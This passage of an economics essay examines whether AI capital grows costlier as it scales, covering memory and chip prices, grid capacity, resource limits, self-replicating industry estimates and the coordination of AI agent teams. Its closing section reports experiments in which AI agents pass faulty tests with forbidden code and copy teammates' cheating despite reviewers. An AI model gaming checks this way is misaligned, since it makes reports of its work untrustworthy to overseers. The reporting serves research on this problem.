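price = 1 + 10 × (machines ordered this year/machines in existence).

Growth drops to about 1.2% a year but never stops, because an economy twice as large can order twice as many machines at the same price. This is an adjustment cost, which slows growth but doesn't cap the size of the economy.

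Suppose instead that the price depends on the number of orders alone:

price = 1 + (machines ordered this year)/10.

With 100 machines, this economy is identical to the previous one. But at 200 machines, 10 wear out each year, and ordering 10 replacements raises the price to 2 units of output per machine. People save 20 units, which buys only those 10 replacements, so growth stops.

The supply curve slopes upward in both economies, but it creates a ceiling only in the second. There the curve doesn't shift as the economy grows, so in the long run even the cost of replacing worn-out machines rises faster than the number of machines. A high price today is therefore evidence for a ceiling only if suppliers can't expand.

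### Learning curves

Suppliers also get better with practice. On a learning curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described a learning curve for aircraft in 1936, and solar panels have had a learning rate of about 20% for decades.

A market can have both learning and an upward-sloping supply curve. Suppose the makers of some component have produced 400 units in total, and buyers double their orders from 100 a year to 200. The price immediately rises by 40%. Orders then stay at 200 a year and nobody opens a new factory, but the price falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles.

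| Years after the jump | Cumulative output | Price, relative to just before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 800 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 0.65 |

The component looks more expensive after two years but is much cheaper after twenty. If orders kept doubling, learning might not offset the effect of demand on price. Each time both orders and cumulative output doubled, the price would be multiplied by 1.4 × 0.8, or 1.12, so it would keep rising. New factories can prevent this by limiting how much extra orders raise the price. With a learning rate of 20%, the price falls in the long run if doubling orders raises it by less than 25%, before learning is counted, once suppliers have had time to build.

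Learning rates are less certain than they look. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared rules for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). The learning curve predicted costs slightly better than the assumption that they fall at a steady rate over time, but the two were hard to tell apart because output had usually grown exponentially. Some of the fall in costs that people attribute to practice may therefore come from research that would have happened anyway.

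### Data centres, memory and chips

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. These totals can't show whether AI capital is getting more expensive, because spending can rise with either price or quantity. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which points to a limit on how fast it could spend its money, though the shortage is temporary.

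Memory accounts for a growing share of the big cloud companies' capital spending. The market researcher TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that this spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If so, spending on everything else would fall by about 9% in 2027. Some of the extra spending on memory would buy more of it, but some would only cover higher prices.

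Contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose by about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and were expected to rise another 20% in the fourth, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a lower fourth-quarter forecast of 10–15%, but that covers only conventional DRAM, not the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

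Forecasters expect DRAM price increases to slow. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that prices will rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters. Prices would still be 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

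Reports about DRAM supply conflict. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect shipments from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. But Yicai (2026) reports in *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* that makers are adding capacity and shipping more. Both could be true if makers are cutting off some customers to serve others. Nearly half of purchases fall under long-term contracts that cap the price, so buyers without one may face a much tighter market than average prices suggest.

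Either way, this looks like a shortage. *GATE* uses an estimate that a chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Supply therefore can't keep up when spending doubles in a year, but it can catch up later. These prices are not evidence that memory has become harder to make. But they could stay high if the few companies that make most of the world's DRAM choose to expand slowly after losing money in past gluts.

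Rental rates for AI chips have risen as well. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, 22% more than a month earlier, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Customers who couldn't get enough of the newer chips were renting old ones. Production costs can't explain the increase, because the owners bought these chips long ago.

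The exact rental price of AI chips is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. One seller's price list gives a cleaner comparison, and TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its rates for Nvidia chips by 17–21% on 1 October. By late November, the newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

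These rents also bear on Albrecht's argument that AI hardware has to earn a high return because it loses value so quickly. *GATE* assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value a year, citing research from 2020. Old chips hold their value in a shortage, so their owners are now losing much less than that. Faster losses will probably resume, perhaps abruptly, when enough new chips arrive.

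### Electricity

PJM operates the largest American electricity market, which serves about 66 million people and includes the cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. It holds yearly auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $333 for 2027–28.

Prices in PJM's July 2026 capacity auction for 2028–29 hit the cap, and the shortfall in reserves grew (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The auction secured 138,318 megawatts (PJM, 2026). PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Data-centre demand could grow by another 70,000 megawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet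 capacity shortfall*), which is about half of what the July auction secured.

The auction price is a poor measure of what more power costs. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) attributes much of the increase to the design of the auctions, and estimates that errors in PJM's grid model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The cap, however, holds the price below what buyers would have paid. Part of the increase therefore comes from a shortage of power plants and part from rules, which could keep prices high for as long as they last.

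Even the record capacity price adds little to the cost of AI. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Reserving that much capacity at $333 per megawatt-day costs about $170 a year, while renting the chip all year at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000. A tenfold increase in the capacity price would add about 6% to the cost of renting the chip.

Waiting for a grid connection matters more. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that large new data centres might wait up to seven years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that new power plants also face long waits. A typical American plant completed in 2023 had applied to connect nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008.

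A queue is an adjustment cost, and developers can avoid some of it by generating power on site. But this queue was growing well before the AI boom, so it seems more likely to last than the other cost increases in this section, though the cause seems to be slow permitting and grid planning more than any physical limit.

### The cost of a fixed level of capability

The cost of a given piece of work depends on software as well as equipment prices, and software keeps improving. According to studies that *GATE* cites, the computing needed to train a model to a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, a fall of about 40–60% a year. The price of computing would have to rise by at least 68% a year to cancel that out.

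The price of using models has fallen even faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad exam. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024. Price drops this large are easiest to achieve for simple abilities. Companies still spend more on AI than they used to because they keep moving to more capable models and giving them more work.

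Binder (2026) similarly argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even if AI that can do all human work cost as much as people at first, it would cost a fraction as much within a year. He gives no rate of decline, and his examples are tasks that AI already does cheaply, such as transcription and routine translation.

The fall in cost lasts because a better algorithm stays available after a shortage ends. In *GATE*, better software makes every existing chip more productive, whereas better hardware helps only through new purchases. But software efficiency in the model has a maximum, and near it the cost of AI work would depend mostly on hardware and power costs.

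### Investment costs in factories

In *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006) studied the cost of adding capital, using records from about 7,000 large American manufacturing plants between 1972 and 1988. If adjustment costs were purely convex, two small additions would cost less than one big one, so plants would spread out their investment.

The plants instead invested unevenly. They invested almost nothing in about 8% of yearly observations, and an amount exceeding a fifth of their capital in about 19%. Cooper and Haltiwanger tested which kinds of cost could reproduce this pattern. The best fit combined convex costs, fixed costs such as the disruption of stopping production to install machines, and losses on reselling used equipment.

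Fixed costs favour building a lot at once, which counters the effect of convex costs. Data centres have fixed costs too, since a site needs permits, a substation and a grid connection whether it holds ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

Individual plants invest in bursts, but these largely average out across thousands of plants, and Cooper and Haltiwanger found that convex adjustment costs alone described total investment fairly well. A model of the whole economy can therefore reasonably assume convex adjustment costs even if individual firms don't face them. But this evidence is about the cost of changing the amount of capital, so it can't show whether capital costs more per unit when there is more of it.

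### How growth models treat the cost of building

*GATE* describes the cost per unit of computing as rising "super-linearly with the scale of compute investments", which sounds like an argument for a ceiling. Its equation is about speed, though. If new computing bought in a year is a fraction x of the existing stock, then the average price, relative to buying very slowly, is

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1]/(χax).

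Here a sets how strong the effect is, and χ sets how sharply it curves. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2. The size of the stock appears only through x, so a 50% expansion raises the price by the same proportion in a small economy as in a large one.

Suppose a is 1 and χ is 3. Replacing the 30% of the stock lost each year then costs 1.33 times the undisturbed price per unit. Doubling the stock before losses costs 2.33 times that price per unit, and tripling it costs 4.33 times. If people spend enough each year to double the stock before losses at the undisturbed price, net growth is 70% a year without adjustment costs and about 29% with them. The limit on usable computing in *GATE* comes from heat, not from the cost of building.

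*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, from November 2025, assumes instead that the price of computing depends on the worldwide number of orders and that the supply curve never shifts. If the price rises in proportion to orders, a buyer with four times the budget gets only twice as many chips. The paper bases its limit on how fast capacity can grow on this relationship. But a fixed supply curve could eventually stop growth, as in the economy that stopped at 200 machines, because the cost of replacing old chips would rise faster than the number of chips.

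That assumption is plausible for a year or two. Over longer periods, high prices give chip makers a reason to build factories, which shifts the curve. The paper proposes estimating the curve from published prices and quantities. With data from 2026, that method would measure how the market behaves in a shortage and would probably overstate the long-run cost.

Using 2017 American input-output tables, which show how 402 industries supply one another, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction takes time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely slow this growth, because they are a small part of total output.

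Binder also models the transition, in which costs rise at first. Investors bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods become more expensive. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two the second. Adjustment costs should ease in this way when an economy can expand all its suppliers.

But the method assumes that doubling every industry doubles output, which makes long-run costs linear. The calculation therefore shows how fast an economy could grow if its costs were linear, not whether they would be.

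### Two years or twenty

There is good evidence that, over two years, each additional unit of AI capital costs more than the last. Factories and power lines take longer than two years to build, so a sudden rise in orders mostly raises prices and lengthens queues. A forecast that ignored this would overestimate how fast AI capital grows.

Over twenty years, the evidence mostly suggests that AI capital gets cheaper as it grows. Price records compiled by the computer scientist John McCallum show that the cost of a gigabyte of memory fell more than a millionfold between 1980 and 2020, or by half about every two years, while the industry grew enormously. At that pace, the tripling of memory prices in 2026 reverses only about three years of decline. But the decline had slowed a lot by the 2010s, and at the more recent pace the tripling reverses considerably more years of it.

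The long record is also limited because it covers a period when computers used only a small share of the world's electricity, materials and savings. Their makers could draw more of these from the rest of the economy without raising prices much. AI capital that made up most of the economy could not do that, so its long-run cost could rise if it depended on something scarce that nobody can produce more of.

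## Whether land, energy and materials bring diminishing returns back

Robots can build more robots, chip factories and power stations, but they can't make more land, sunlight or copper ore. So an economy that has automated all work still has inputs that nobody can accumulate. Maußner and Irmen's result for three or more inputs implies that if even one of these is essential, the marginal product of capital, F_K, falls to zero as capital grows. The result doesn't determine how large the economy can get first, which could be twice its present size or a million times its present size.

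### A fixed factor with a small share of income

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed amount of land, W, to the production function:

Y = A F(K, L)^α W^(1−α).

F combines capital and labour with constant returns, and α is now their combined share of income. Once machines can do all the work and people's contribution is negligible, output is close to AK^α W^(1−α), so

F_K = αA(W/K)^(1−α).

This falls to zero as K grows, for any α below one. The Inada condition holds again, with land in the role that labour had in Solow's model, and only technical progress can sustain growth. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so the growth rate of output, g_Y, satisfies

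g_Y = g_A + αg_Y, which gives g_Y = g_A/(1 − α),

where g_A is the rate of technical progress. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and the share is not clearly rising, according to Trammell and Korinek, who cite Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024). At 5%, long-run growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress. When capital earns a third of income and is the only input that accumulates, the multiple is 1.5. With technical progress of 1.2% a year, the American rate since 1950, that is the difference between 24% and 1.8%.

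An economy would take a very long time to reach growth of 24% a year. Suppose people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year, as in the earlier AK example. Output then grows by about 6% a year at first and 11% after 50 years, and its growth rate is still well below 24% after a century.

The size of the fixed share matters even more if technology does not improve. The last column shows how far the same economy could then expand by accumulating capital alone.

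| Share of income earned by fixed inputs | Long-run growth, as a multiple of technical progress | Expansion of capital before growth stops, with no technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (labour is fixed) | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| 20% | 5 | 32-fold |
| 10% | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| 5% | 20 | about 1,000,000-fold |

With a 5% share, diminishing returns are so weak that growth falls only from 5% to 3.9% by the time capital has grown tenfold. If AI also does research, g_A rises with capital, so growth could accelerate despite the shortage of land.

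Adding land to the model makes workers worse off. If machines replace people perfectly, every new machine leaves less land for each worker or machine, so the wage falls. When land's share is 5%, a tenfold increase in the combined workforce of people and machines lowers the wage by about 11%. The earlier result that capital can't lower wages under constant returns covers only two inputs, and land is a third.

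### A fixed factor that machines cannot replace

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that more machines can always make up for having less land per machine. Trammell and Korinek also describe a harsher case, which they credit to Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in which the fixed factor is a gross complement to everything else. Output then has a ceiling even under full automation, and the owners of the fixed factor end up with all the income.

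Suppose resources earn 5% of income now, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and capital is 0.5, and technology doesn't change. Ten times as much capital then produces 6.9 times as much output, and the resource share rises to 34%. A hundred times as much capital produces 16.8 times as much output, with a resource share of 84%. However much capital is added, output can't exceed 20 times today's level. That ceiling depends heavily on σ. It is about twice today's output if σ is 0.2 and 160,000 times today's output if σ is 0.8.

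Trammell and Korinek think a hard constraint of this kind is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, though they consider it optimistic to expect no drag from resources. The low resource share is some evidence for their view, since under gross complementarity it should have risen as capital accumulated. But the share could also have stayed low because technology made resources more productive about as fast as capital accumulated. If so, a sudden burst of capital accumulation could outpace that technology, and the resource share would rise.

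Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) points out that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more efficiently. A reader replied that for most of human history people lived at the Malthusian limit, where population grew until land ran short. Each claim is right about a different period, and it isn't obvious which period is the better guide to an economy whose robot population can double in a year or two.

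### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year comes from a series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, who trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work but used present-day production methods.

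Binder combines the American input-output tables with data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out. Each industry's output must cover the materials that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out capital, and new capital. Binder then uses a method that goes back to John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest rate.

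Suppose an economy has one industry, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, requires 70 cents of capital and wears out 8 cents of that capital. This leaves 42 cents, which is enough to expand the capital by 60% a year if people reinvest all of it. If they reinvested only a quarter of the 50 cents left after paying for materials, 8 of those 12.5 cents would replace worn-out capital, and the capital would grow by about 6% a year.

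Binder adds robots and data centres to the real tables. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four employees, because it works nearly all the time. One server replaces more than a hundred workers, assuming that matching a brain takes 10^15 operations a second. Each row of the table adds one cost to those above it and shows the resulting growth rate. A rate of 0.69 means output doubles in a year.

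| Costs included | Factories run as they do now | Factories staffed around the clock | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost for labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| More expensive minerals and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With every cost included, output doubles in about three years if factories run as they do now, and in 2.2 years if they run around the clock. A doubling time of about a year is therefore closer to the fastest that current methods allow than to a forecast.

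The series also qualifies Binder's later claim that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely matter. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing workers takes ten times as much computing, growth with round-the-clock staffing falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Restrepo's range of estimates for the brain's computing power would raise the computing requirement at least tenfold.

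Davidson and Hadshar used different methods and also tentatively concluded that the number of robots could double in about a year with current physical technology. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### Construction delays

Machines that enter service today come from output that the economy produced when it was smaller. If capital could grow at rate r without delays, and every machine takes τ years to build, the actual rate g satisfies

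g = r e^(−gτ).

When r is 0.8, a one-year delay reduces growth to about 0.49. Making every machine ten times as productive would then raise growth only to about 1.6, because the faster the economy grows, the more expansion it loses with each month of waiting. But a delay can't stop growth altogether, because this loss shrinks to zero as growth does.

In the full model, buildings matter most. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average delays were two years for structures and six months for equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

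Energy similarly limits the speed of growth. The fourth part of the series uses the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If the payback time is one year and the system's entire output goes into building more of the same, energy production can double no faster than about every eight months. Lighter designs could shorten the payback time, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* reports that Binder has sketched a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour.

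### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for growth this fast. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Binder models the switch with 71 industries, keeping consumption at or above its current level.

Machinery and metal production could double within months. Energy takes longest, because power stations need a lot of capital and the industry is already large. Binder estimates that the first doubling of energy production would take about four years if people reinvest half of output and construction delays average half a year. If they reinvest 30% and delays average a year, it would take nearly seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment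 for parts saves a few months at most.

Binder thinks more is possible after the switch than present-day production methods suggest. American industry spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised the capital used per unit of output. As a result, the maximum rate at which the economy could have copied itself, if labour had been free, more than halved between 1947 and 2017. Cheap robot labour could make some older methods worthwhile again, and robots don't need offices. With these changes and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This is more speculative than the original estimate, partly because some of the limits on how cheaply equipment can be built are rough judgements from an AI model rather than measurements.

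### Objections to the estimate

In the most serious objection from readers, one argued that advanced chip production is so complex and slow to expand that chips could become the main bottleneck after a few doublings, or even at the first. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that the industry could offset long lead times by expanding production. Binder also acknowledged that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables.

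That concession matters because the tables combine the most advanced chips with much simpler ones, so they can't show whether the few companies that make the most specialised equipment could double their output every year. Even with a small share of total capital, these companies could limit robot production if every robot needs the most advanced chips. The estimate is more likely to hold if robots can run on older kinds of chip, which are probably easier to make in bulk.

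Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that owners could keep building factories, or that governments could use the output in an arms race. The reader who had raised the question thought these scenarios were possible but very different from ordinary economic growth. The objection is about how much people would choose to reinvest, not how fast machines could multiply. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

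*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* disagrees with Binder mostly about whether robots that can operate new machines count as today's technology. It says that today's technology could not expand the capital stock tenfold in ten years at any reasonable cost. That expansion would require growth of 26% a year, and the paper's benchmark is South Korea's growth of about 13%. But South Korea needed people to operate its new machines, whereas Binder assumes that robots can already do so.

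### The scale at which resources run short

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who expect physical limits to stop growth rarely say how much growth the limits would allow. We can use Binder's figures to work this out for several resources.

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil extracted so far went into building today's capital stock. Expanding that stock fivefold by the same methods would take 2,500–3,500 billion barrels. A reader pointed out that companies already make oil from coal and natural gas, and Binder agreed that the limit applies only to current methods. Natural gas would become a constraint when the economy reached about eight to ten times its present size, and using coal would damage the climate long before coal ran out.

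An economy could switch to electricity instead, but it would grow more slowly. At projected 2030 costs and with round-the-clock staffing, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too high for a grid that relies on solar alone.

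Metals matter less, because mining is a small part of the economy. Copper is the most important exception. Its average ore grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, so miners have to process more rock for each tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much copper as has been mined so far.

If the economy grew to ten times its current size, copper ore would contain only about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much mining capital as today. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary minerals instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, which limits the effect of copper scarcity. Iron ore, which the fastest-growing economy would need in far larger quantities, would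 take only 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne at the same scale.

Trammell and Korinek note that rare-earth metals are spread throughout the Earth's crust, so an economy with enough energy could keep refining them. In the long run, then, many shortages of materials become shortages of energy. Sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people currently use it, so capturing 1% of that sunlight would provide about 50 times current energy use.

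Waste heat could become a problem before people use all the available sunlight. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which now amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundred times as much heat would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add much less heat than fuels or reactors, since the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway.

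The table shows how soon the economy would reach each limit if its use of energy and materials grew in proportion to output.

| Limit | Size of the economy, relative to today | Time to reach it, doubling every year | Time to reach it, growing 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil | about 4 times | 2 years | 28 years |
| Conventional copper ore | about 10 times | 3 years | 47 years |
| Waste heat from fuels and reactors | about 100 times | 7 years | 94 years |
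| All sunlight at the Earth's surface | over 5,000 times | 12 years | 175 years |

Land, energy and materials limit the level of output, though better technology can raise those limits by getting more from each unit of energy or metal. Construction delays and energy payback times, like adjustment costs, limit only the growth rate. An economy could therefore double every year or two for a decade while returns to capital hardly fell, and then face strongly diminishing returns within a few more doublings.

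## Whether more AI systems working together produce proportionately more

Even an economy with plenty of chips, energy and land might get less from each additional AI system, because systems that work together have to divide tasks, pass on results and check one another. Stiefenhofer cites this coordination burden as one of the main reasons V(K), the running cost of AI capital, should be convex. Experiments confirm this burden within teams, but it raises unit costs across a whole economy only if people can't split the work among separate teams.

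### Competence and coordination

The most detailed model of the problem comes from Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. In their main example, each agent (a person or an AI copy) has some skill at coding, some skill at writing and some ability to coordinate. In a firm with m agents, output per agent is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

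L is the firm's competence, which depends on the agents' average level in two skills and is low if either is weak. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. In the third factor, c is the agents' average coordination ability. If c is below one, a larger firm loses more from strained attention than it gains from agents building on one another's work.

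The table shows what the formula gives when L is one.

| Coordination, c | Best firm size | Output per agent at that size | Output per agent in a firm of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | about 17 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.05 | no limit | rises without limit | 11.5 |

Doubling competence doubles output at every firm size, so the best size stays the same. In the example, AI that coordinates as well as the average person works best in firms of about seven copies, even if it codes and writes better than any person.

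The general model assumes only that a large firm's output approaches Am^γ, where m is the number of agents and A is a constant. Output per agent is then Am^(γ−1), which grows without bound if γ is above one. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". The cost of producing a quantity Q grows in proportion to Q^(1/γ), so when γ is 1.05, doubling output raises cost by about 94%.

If that held for the whole economy, returns to capital would increase, though slowly at first. The AK economy from earlier sections, which grows at 5% a year, would grow at about 9% once its capital had multiplied a thousandfold.

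### Why a limit on team size does not make costs convex

When γ is below one, a firm can avoid most of the loss by staying small. With coordination of 0.75, a million agents in one firm produce 0.18 each, but the same agents in firms of six produce about 15 times as much. Another million agents organised the same way would add the same amount. Imas and colleagues prove that total cost then rises at most in proportion to output, if the rent on a machine stays the same. Solow made a similar point about industries that expand by adding firms of the best size.

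Coordination would therefore limit what AI capital can produce only if it got harder between teams as well as within them. The model can't rule this out, because its firms sell finished products and don't need parts from one another. Real firms depend on suppliers, and finding them, writing contracts and settling disputes all take time and money.

People already coordinate across firms through prices, and AI systems might do the same. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial marketplace in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents gradually took on specialised roles in tasks including mathematics, finance and hardware design. This is early evidence that markets can organise AI agents, but it doesn't show how much it would cost to coordinate millions of them.

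The companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), applies the model to economic change and emphasises coordination thresholds as well as skills. According to Imas, one reason AI has become much more capable without visibly changing the economy is that most benchmarks test a single agent, while the economy consists of competing organisations. If coordination improves, industries could reorganise quite suddenly. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure. In the paper's example, AI with average human abilities lowers specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90, but everyone keeps their job.

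But growth by accumulation doesn't require AI to cross the coordination threshold. AI with γ below one could still replace people in small firms, and the economy could grow by copying those firms.

### What happens when teams of agents get larger

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) finds in its review of earlier work that teams of AI agents tend to help with tasks that can be divided into parts, but can do worse than a single agent when a task's steps depend closely on one another.

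*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, some of which can't start until others finish. Suppose a task has 100 one-hour steps, and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order has 20. Five agents might finish in 20 hours instead of the 100 that one agent would need, but fifty agents couldn't finish any sooner.

Agents also spend effort communicating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of up to nine agents and found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents. According to Imas and colleagues, adding agents in that study reduced performance on sequential planning by 39–70%, and teams without coordination amplified errors by up to 17 times.

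*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams of copies of one model and found that performance typically rose with team size up to a peak and then fell. It fell most on logic and abstract algebra. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, dropped by about 27% when the team grew from one agent to eight. Token use grew with the square of team size.

If every agent reads what every other agent writes, the number of communication links should grow roughly with the square of the number of agents. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, but if one acts as coordinator and the others communicate only with it, there are 15 links. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests a broadly similar structure. Output per agent first rose with team size and then fell, and limiting who communicated with whom reduced the loss.

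Larger teams often achieve more in total even when each agent achieves less. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks with 20 agents than with 10. But a measure of how efficiently the agents turned requests into finished work fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. Larger teams generally did better and always cost more. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team of five overtook the team of seven after about the fifth task, because the smaller team learned more from experience.

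The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as having one agent do three to five times as much thinking (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). A team of four used about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, but could theoretically finish in half the time. Imas and colleagues treat Ord's exponent, between 0.48 and 0.68, as an estimate of γ, and conclude that γ for today's AI is well below the threshold of one.

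Ord's exponent is an imperfect measure of γ. It compares a team with one agent that thinks for longer about the same problem, so it measures how much efficiency is lost by splitting up the work to finish sooner. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the value of the time saved. Ten agents working on ten unrelated problems don't lose efficiency this way. The exponent is more relevant to research on a single hard problem, where it corresponds to λ, the returns to research effort.

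Many of these experiments used models that are now old, and coordination seems to be improving. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports a test by the coding company Cursor in which agents built SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. A better-coordinated swarm produced work of similar quality to an older swarm's at a fraction of the cost. Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations for agents, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) now thinks AI can learn to organise the work itself.

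The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, cited by Imas and colleagues, sees less progress. He said in September 2026 that agents trained together easily end up working independently. He attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that can see one another's work can also copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by writing forbidden code. Of the agents that saw a teammate pass by cheating, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

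Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% at the end when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

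Checking the work didn't stop cheating from spreading. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated.

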